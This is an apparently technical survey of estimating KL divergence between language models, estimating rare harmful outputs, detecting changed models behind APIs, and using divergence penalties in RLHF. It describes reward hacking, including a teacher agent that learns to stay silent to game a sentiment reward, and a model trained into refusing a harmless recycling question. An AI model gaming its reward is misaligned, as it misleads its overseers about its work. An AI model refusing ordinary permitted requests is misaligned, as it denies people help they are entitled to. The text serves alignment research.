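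When responses vary in length, converting nats per response to nats per token gives different results depending on whether one averages before or after dividing by length. Suppose half of a model's replies are 10-token refusals, half are 1,000-token answers, and each reply has a log-ratio of 1 nat. Dividing the average divergence by the average length gives 0.002 nats per token. Dividing each reply's log-ratio by its own length and then averaging gives 0.05, because the short refusals count as much as the long answers.

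### How many responses an estimate needs

For a small weight change d, a token's log-ratio is about −dᵀs, where s is the score. Its variance is dᵀFd, which is twice the token's KL divergence. These variances add up along a response, so if the divergence is K nats per response, a response's log-ratio has a standard deviation of about √(2K). Estimating the divergence with a relative error of 10% requires about 200/K responses, which is 20 for a divergence of 10 nats and 20,000 for a divergence of 0.01 nats. The small divergences that a developer would most like to confirm are therefore the hardest to measure accurately. With 100 responses and a true divergence of 0.01 nats, the estimate is negative about a quarter of the time, even though a KL divergence is never negative.

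Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, remove part of this noise with little extra computation. A network already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position, so they replace the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions. The only remaining randomness is in which response is sampled, and no term can be negative.

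They compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. Both estimators averaged 6.76 nats per response. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the plain estimator and 0.11 for the exact-token version, which therefore needs about half as many samples for the same precision. (A standard deviation of 0.16 over 512 prompts implies about 3.6 nats for a single response, close to the √(2 × 6.76) = 3.7 from the rule above.) The saving should be larger when the models are closer together, because nearly all the noise then comes from which token the model picks.

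Many reinforcement learning libraries use a different correction, which John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds q/p − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero under p and makes every sample's contribution non-negative. For two nearly identical models, it cuts the standard deviation at 0.01 nats per response from 0.14 to roughly 0.014. On the film reviews it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, so the sampled ratios q/p must have averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability. The same bias would appear if the samples missed a few negative reviews, which the trained model almost never writes but the original often did.

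One can also compute exact next-token divergences on a fixed body of text, which avoids sampling responses. This is repeatable and gives every model the same contexts, which helps when comparing successive checkpoints. But the chain rule no longer applies, because neither model generated the contexts. If a new model has learned to open with an unusual phrase, the fixed text may contain no context that follows that phrase.

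### Zeros, tokenizers and unknown prompts

A softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, but many systems sample from a truncated distribution. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, such as 90%, and drops the rest. If only the reference uses it, the model can produce tokens that the reference cannot, so the divergence is infinite. If only the model uses it, truncation adds up to −log 0.9 = 0.105 nats per token, or 105 nats over 1,000 tokens, even if the two networks are identical. A comparison of models therefore needs the same sampling settings for both, preferably with no truncation.

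Different tokenizers cause a subtler problem because the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. The text's probability is the sum over all of these splits, so scoring only one understates it. Picozzi avoids this by converting each next-token distribution into a distribution over the first byte of the text that follows. Any two models can then be compared over the same 257 outcomes, one for each byte value and one for special tokens. Merging outcomes cannot increase the KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound.

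The choice of prompts is harder to settle, because developers don't know what users will type. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. A divergence measured on one wording may therefore be a very poor predictor of the divergence on another.

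Angell and colleagues use extreme value theory to extrapolate risk to new prompts. If a share s of prompts carries a risk above some threshold, the chance that n new prompts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is 63%. Their predictions matched held-out prompts well, but they split rewordings of the same requests at random, so nearly every request had versions on both sides of the split, whereas real users will make some requests unlike any in the test set.

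### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model gives some dangerous response with probability one in a million, and the reference gives it with probability one in a billion. That response adds 10⁻⁶ × log 1,000 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats to KL(model ‖ reference). It takes about 3 million samples from the model to have a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once. If the models also differ harmlessly by 0.01 nats per response, an estimate from 10,000 responses has a standard error of 0.0014 nats, about 200 times the contribution of the dangerous response. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million response would occur 2,500 times a day.

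More samples would not solve this, because even an exact limit on the divergence is a weak guarantee against rare disasters. With a limit of 0.01 nats per response, a behaviour that the reference model produces once in a billion responses can rise to about one in 1,250. A measured distance near zero is therefore no evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent. Checking for that requires estimating the probability of the behaviour itself.

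Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. They sampled 10,000 responses per request from each model and had an automated judge score them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The judge's errors may have inflated the larger figures. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests that a model always answers safely will show at least one "harmful" response.

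Importance sampling gets by with fewer samples. It draws responses from a second model u that misbehaves often, and corrects for the difference by averaging

h(x) p(x) / u(x),

where p is the model under study and h(x) is 1 if the judge flags response x and 0 otherwise. In the ideal case, u produces the one-in-a-million behaviour half the time and every flagged response has the same weight. A relative error of 10% then takes 100 samples instead of 100 million. In practice the weights vary, and the number of samples needed grows roughly as e^K, where K is the KL divergence to u from the ideal distribution, which is p restricted to flagged responses. At 3 nats that is about 20 samples, and at 10 nats it is 22,000.

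Angell and colleagues build u by adding a steering vector to the model's activations. To keep u close to p, they mix the two models' next-token probabilities or switch back to p after the first few tokens, and they choose the settings that minimize an estimate of K. Mixing in some of p also guarantees that u can give every response p can. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The method requires the model's weights. Their comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had found nothing, so it doesn't validate much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² they give for one request to Phi-4.

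Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response without using a second model. Their weighted ensemble method generates many responses in parallel from the original model and pauses at checkpoints to group the partial responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. It copies responses in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses, and it is unbiased regardless of how the responses are grouped.

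They tested it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million direct samples, then gave each method 14,336 samples. Direct sampling would find no toxic stories in 84% of runs of that size. The best version of the new method estimated the probability as zero in 2.9% of runs, and Angell and colleagues' method did so in 10.9%.

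The spread of the estimates is less encouraging. Direct sampling would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the probability itself. The best weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, and importance sampling had 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, worse than direct sampling. These figures seem inconsistent with a 10- to 20-fold saving, perhaps partly because Angell and colleagues measured error on a logarithmic scale, which heavily penalizes estimates of zero. The reference value is also uncertain, since a million samples at that probability contain only about 13 toxic stories.

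Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues loosened the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from methods that sample from a biased model were about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the original kind of toxic story. Estimates from ensembles that grouped samples by the model's internal activations stayed within about 2% of the true value.

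All of this concerns rare responses to a given prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats the search for rare prompts as a separate problem, which needs its own methods because text is discrete and hard to vary gradually.

### When an interface hides the probabilities

Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, or the probabilities of a few tokens. The access available then limits which comparison is possible:

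| Method | Needed from the model | Needed from the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | Responses and their probabilities | Probabilities of those responses | KL divergence |
| Exact next-token divergence | Responses and full distributions | Full distributions over the same vocabulary | KL divergence, with less noise |
| Two-sample test | Text | Text | Whether the two differ |
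| Rank test | One response per prompt | Responses and token probabilities | Whether the two differ |
| Importance sampling | Weights | Nothing | Probability of one behaviour |
| Local Fisher estimate | Weights | Weights of the same architecture | KL divergence for small changes |
| Tables of Fisher–Rao distances | Full distributions | Full distributions, any vocabulary | Similarity of the two tables |

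The best-known test that uses only text is from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). It collects responses to the same prompts from both systems and measures the agreement between two responses by counting the positions where they have the same token. If the systems are identical, responses from different systems agree as much, on average, as responses from the same one. The test statistic is the average agreement within the first system's responses plus that within the second's, minus twice the average agreement between the two systems' responses. Shuffling the responses between the two samples many times and recomputing the statistic shows how large it can get by chance.

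For one-token responses, this statistic estimates the sum of squared differences in probability. Like the Brier score, it therefore does not account for how rare an outcome originally was, and it cannot be converted into nats.

Gao and colleagues' test detected changes such as reduced numerical precision and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%, using ten 50-token responses to each of 25 prompts and a 5% false alarm rate. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest reduction in precision. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the published weights. Some differed more than the outputs of an entirely different model would have.

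*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. On a smaller model at reduced precision, the same kind of test succeeded less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, roughly the rate expected from false alarms alone. The paper also found large distances between unmodified copies of one model running on different software. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that a provider changed the model, and a negative result doesn't prove that two models are close. At a divergence of 0.01 nats per response, even a test with access to every probability would need about 300 responses to reach odds of 20 to 1.

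Any access to probabilities helps a great deal. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one response per prompt from the service and ranks its probability among about 100 responses from a local copy of the reference. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request one token and track the average log-probability the service reports for each candidate token. They detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also relies on the first token, and covers changes such as new system prompts and further reinforcement learning. Tests this sensitive will flag many harmless updates, so they are better for deciding when to look more closely than for measuring how much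 a model has changed.

Agents act by calling tools, so their choice of tool may matter more than their text. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the two-sample test to those choices. Two samples count as agreeing only if they come from the same prompt template and the agent picked the same option in both. Because there are few options, these choices are much easier to compare than long texts.

### Estimates from the Fisher matrix

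When the model is a slightly modified copy of the reference, ½ dᵀFd estimates the divergence without sampling any responses. In a given context, it equals half the variance of the first-order change in the logits, with tokens weighted by the reference's probabilities, so one can calculate it without computing F. Averaged over contexts, it approximates the per-token divergence. Picozzi's tests on activations showed that the estimate is accurate for small changes, but it misses rare behaviour even more badly than sampling does. If a single token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by 6.9 and the estimate is ½ × 10⁻⁹ × 6.9² = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The true KL(model ‖ reference) is about 250 times larger.

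The Fisher matrix can also describe a dataset. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) compares two datasets by the cosine between their empirical Fisher matrices, computed for the output layer of one model. A high cosine means that gradients from the two datasets lie along similar directions. As in K-FAC, each score is an activation a times an error vector e, here with one entry per vocabulary token, so the inner product of the two matrices is the average of (aᵀa′)²(eᵀe′)² over pairs of examples, one from each dataset. Both datasets must use the same vocabulary.

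With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the average outer product of the error vectors alone would take up 61 GiB. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, uses random projections to compress each dataset into a 16 KB signature in one pass. Sweeney tested it on picking the dataset whose fine-tuning would transfer best to a target task. When the tasks shared a prompt and differed only in the words used for the answers, the activations were identical, and a method based on them was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. FisherSketch was right 66.7% of the time. On more natural differences between datasets, it was only competitive with activation-based methods. FisherSketch also compares datasets by cosine, which ignores the size of the matrices and so doesn't measure how far fine-tuning will move a model.

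Picozzi compares whole models, even ones with different vocabularies. For each model, Picozzi takes 200 sentence beginnings and computes the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair, giving a table of 19,900 distances. The agreement between two models is the rank correlation between their tables, so it is high if the same pairs of contexts have similar next-token distributions in both models. Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that aren't transformers, the average correlation was 0.88. The same comparison using distances between middle-layer activations gave 0.62. Models with different tokenizers reached 0.91 when Picozzi used the distributions over first bytes.

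Two models can agree closely on this measure and still be far apart in KL divergence. Between Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.93, but the median divergence was 0.23 nats per context, averaged over the two directions. At that rate, about 13 tokens would be enough to tell the models apart at odds of 20 to 1. Picozzi found that the models' disagreements in one context were nearly unrelated to their distributions in other contexts, so these disagreements hardly changed the order of the distances.

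Picozzi suggests using such tables to audit successive versions of a model, but they miss one kind of change that an auditor would care about. If a copy of a model swapped the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry" in every context, it would start to comply wherever the original starts to refuse. The swap only renames outcomes, which leaves every Fisher–Rao distance unchanged, so the two models' tables would be identical and their correlation exactly 1. Yet in a context where the original assigns probability 0.99 to "Sorry" and 0.01 to "Sure", the KL divergence between the two models' distributions is 4.5 nats.

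## Penalising divergence from a trusted policy

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually start by asking people to compare pairs of responses. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. From that reward they subtract a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

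### The objective and its solution

Consider a single prompt. Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of response y, π_ref(y) the reference's probability of the same response, and r(y) its reward. The standard objective is

maximize E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the average taken over responses from π. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. To find the solution, define a candidate policy

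π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*, the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by β. π* multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by exp(reward difference/β). If there are only two possible responses, and the reference gives the better one a probability of 0.01, a reward advantage of 1 raises that probability to 0.07 with β = 0.5 and to 0.996 with β = 0.1.

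Some methods limit the divergence instead of penalising it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes that the solution has the same form, with β chosen so that the divergence equals the limit.

### What the penalty is meant to prevent

The reward model is trained on people's judgments of responses from an early version of the model, so its predictions are less reliable for responses that this version would rarely give. Reward hacking happens when training exploits the resulting prediction errors, raising the predicted reward without improving the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists some typical results, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches very wrong answers. The penalty is meant to keep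 the policy close to responses for which the reward model's predictions are reliable.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in 2023 by training against an imperfect proxy reward while tracking a separate "true" one. The proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, while the true reward rose and then fell.

Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2 KL). A divergence of 10 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations in the proxy reward, whatever the training algorithm. A normally distributed reward reaches this limit exactly, because reweighting the reference by exp(r/β) raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²).

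### The cost of a one-in-a-million response

Raising the probability of a response from q to p costs at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

nats. The cost is lowest when all other responses keep their relative probabilities. For a response that the reference gives once in a million times:

| New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Per token, over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
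| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 13.6 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.014 |

A policy can give this response every time and stay within a seemingly strict allowance of 0.014 nats per token. If it does so on only 1% of prompts, the average divergence over all prompts is 0.14 nats per response.

If divergence is penalised instead of limited, the response reaches a probability of one half once its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 13.8β, which is 0.69 for β = 0.05.

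Another way to judge the size of a KL divergence is to compare it with the divergence caused by choosing the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference. Mroueh proves that this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 1.8 nats for 16 responses. The bound reaches 13.8 nats when n is about 2.7 million.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

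"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. Since those responses score at least t, the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P(U > t)), which goes to zero as t grows because the heavy tail makes the logarithm grow more slowly than t.

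Suppose, for example, that the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. The table gives the divergence needed to raise the mean reward by 10 using only responses that score above a threshold. The last column is the chi-squared divergence from the reference q to the new policy p, Σ (p − q)²/q.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
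|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.68 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.098 | 45,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000067 | 0.0002 | 44 million |

The same gain in expected reward requires less KL divergence when the high-reward responses are rarer and more extreme. If the reward were normally distributed with the same variance, a gain of 10 would require 67 nats.

The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Reweighting whole responses according to their rewards makes the divergence between the policies equal to the divergence between the reward distributions. If true quality is light-tailed, a small divergence hardly changes average true quality, so the proxy reward rises without any real benefit. In the earlier solution, Z is infinite for every β, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

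The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would usually find them. A model with a finite context also has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, though they could behave that way over the range that matters.

To check, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked light-tailed, though the larger model's result on random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence found 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 while diverging from the trusted policy by 13.35 nats. The search covered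 a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and newer reward models may differ, but these results are evidence against the catastrophic case for models of this kind.

Light tails aren't enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality is unbounded. Independence probably fails in practice. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model makes large errors only on responses with quality between -1 and 1. Selecting ever higher rewards then mostly selects large errors, and average quality approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the selected responses concentrate near the top of the range where errors occur.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and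 Hilton saw true reward fall.

A simple remedy for heavy tails is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses as its reward the predicted probability that people would prefer a response to a reference response. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, so Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average reward can rise, in the same way that it limits the rise in any single probability. Kwa and colleagues caution that bounding can distort objectives that are in fact heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to avoid huge losses.

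The alternative is to change the penalty. A policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the example above, a gain of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133, however rare the responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the related Rényi divergence,

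D_α(p ‖ q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ p^α q^(1−α),

which approaches KL divergence as α goes to 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. In the example, D₂ rises from 8.4 to 17.6 nats as the threshold goes from 100 to 1,000,000. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the reward gain for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy reward closer to the true one than KL did. They had made those rewards heavy-tailed deliberately or attacked them with chosen tokens, so the experiments test the remedy and not how common the problem is.

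### When the reference only imitates a trusted agent

The reference policy is usually an imitation, trained to predict what people write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a policy can stay close to an imitation of trusted people without staying close to the people themselves.

One reason is that KL divergence violates the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, while the imitator and the trained policy both take it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.005 nats, and the divergence from the trained policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the trained policy to the person is infinite. Training an imitator reduces only the divergence from the person to the imitator.

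Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which mixes the predictions of all computer programs, giving a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L). The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program in the mixture and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Modify the program so that it behaves as before until the event occurs, and afterwards follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
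3. Past data can't distinguish the two programs. If the change adds Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
4. After the event, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's predictions therefore comes from reward-maximizing programs. Following their policy costs at most Δ log 2 nats in total, however long it continues.

The extra length depends on how simply one can describe the reward, the event and a number that depends on the history. If the extra length is 200 bits, the divergence is at most 139 nats, or 0.00014 nats per token over a million tokens. More training data helps very little. Some simple events will occur in the added data and no longer be unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

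The theorem is alarming only if maximizing the reward is dangerous and the agent can find out how to do it. Language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model from 2023. A reinforcement learning agent played a teacher, with the original Mixtral as its reference, and a copy of Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The agent's network was designed so that its KL divergence from the reference could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

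With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral. The teacher used most of its allowance to start this pattern, and continuing it added little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher partly succeeded. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher. Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit lowered the divergence per token but didn't make empty replies less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

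A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this. If they are right, the agent diverges more from people than from the model that imitates them, but they didn't measure this. The experiment supports the claim that a real language model gives simple but non-human behaviour enough probability for training to amplify it. It doesn't test whether dangerous, reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple.

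They also show that total variation would be a worse choice than KL. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference is perfect. If the KL divergence is finite, the policy at least can't do anything that is impossible under the reference.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator gives them 0.5 and 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help.

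If the set contains the true model of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. With suitable settings, the set keeps the true model with high probability.

The cubes of the probability of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time, so requests must become rare but need not stop. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, there would be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Computation is the larger obstacle, since nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues warn that an ensemble of networks could miss a relevant possibility.

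*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that maximizes expected reward almost all the time and defers to mentors with a frequency that goes to zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when a situation looks so unfamiliar that the agent can't rule out an irreparable error. Both papers offer theoretical results about learning agents, not yet methods for training language models.

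Experiments give some support to the worry about imitation in new situations. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained agents, including one based on Llama 3.2, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks much less well. A fine-tuned reference policy may therefore be least trustworthy in new situations, where the penalty is most needed.

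### Limiting the states a policy reaches

Small changes to individual actions can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward includes the cost of treatment. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions a policy reaches.

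They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Let ρ be this correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error, where the error has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under a new policy, the average error can't exceed √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives

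true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. With ρ = 0.5, the same proxy gain and divergence do not guarantee any true gain. A policy that makes a one-in-a-million outcome certain has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, so with ρ = 0.9 the proxy would have to improve by 436 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any true gain.

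Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the occupancy divergence by training a second network to distinguish one policy's states and actions from the other's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the best penalty strength for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the chat task, a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat |
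|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement comes from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and very little from replacing KL with chi-squared. In the chat task, results for the two divergences differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, and the theoretical value depends on ρ, which is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would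 make them easier to use.

Part of the weakness of action penalties may again come from measuring divergence per step. Action divergences add up over an episode, as token divergences do over a response, and their total limits how far the final states can differ. A glucose episode has 5,760 steps, so 0.001 nats per step adds up to about 5.8 nats.

When a chatbot answers a single message, the whole response counts as one action, so occupancy and action penalties are the same. The penalties differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools, as Laidlaw and colleagues expected future models to do. Their result is therefore more relevant to current AI agents than it was to the chatbots of 2024, but their multi-step experiments used small simulated environments rather than language models.

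### Choosing a divergence

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) solves the penalised objective for f-divergences. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an increasing function of the reward, and that function is the inverse of the derivative of f. For KL the function is exponential. For chi-squared it is linear, and responses with low enough rewards get probability zero. Making a response a million times as likely as under the reference policy therefore requires a reward advantage of about 13.8 times the penalty weight under KL, but about two million times under chi-squared.

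The table compares several penalties for a response with a reference probability of one in a million. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

| Penalty | Raising it to 1% | Raising it to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.67 |
| KL(reference ‖ model) | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| KL(model ‖ reference) | 0.082 | 13.6 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
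| Chi-squared | 100 | 980,000 |

A developer can scale any row by changing the penalty's weight, so the ratio between the columns matters more than the size of the numbers. The usual KL penalty is less than a hundredth as large when the policy gives the response 1% of the time as when it gives it 99% of the time. The Rényi penalty is a third as large, so it discourages occasional reward hacking much more.

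Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, so a large enough reward can always outweigh it. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with two actions, where the reference policy takes the better action 2% of the time and that action's reward is 0.6 higher. The best policy takes the better action 6.3% of the time under a KL penalty and 90.5% under a Jensen–Shannon penalty. The paper treats the KL result as too cautious, which is reasonable if the reward is right, but the penalty is meant to make the policy cautious when the reward might be wrong.

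*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers a penalty equal to the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences. The solution behaves like the KL solution for responses that become less likely, so none gets probability zero, and like the chi-squared solution for responses that become much more likely.

Changing the divergence doesn't correct errors in the reward. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests using a learned reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, whose objective includes the KL penalty, refused even to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Mixing in human preference data during training largely prevented this. The f-divergences compare good responses with bad ones, as in Haldar's earlier work, and no single divergence was best across the tasks.

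### Repairing the reward or dropping the penalty

If the reward model is the source of the problem, developers can improve it instead of restricting the policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward and repeatedly collect preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and the reference policy's. They use these preferences to learn a correction, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that people reject. On the traffic, pandemic, glucose and gridworld tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, the repaired reward gave better policies than the original reward with the best of their penalties. The comparison isn't quite even, because the repair uses extra preference labels, which the experiments simulated from the true reward. In the glucose task, very long training against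 the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it doesn't overestimate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on this reward model did well without a KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the penalty made a large difference.

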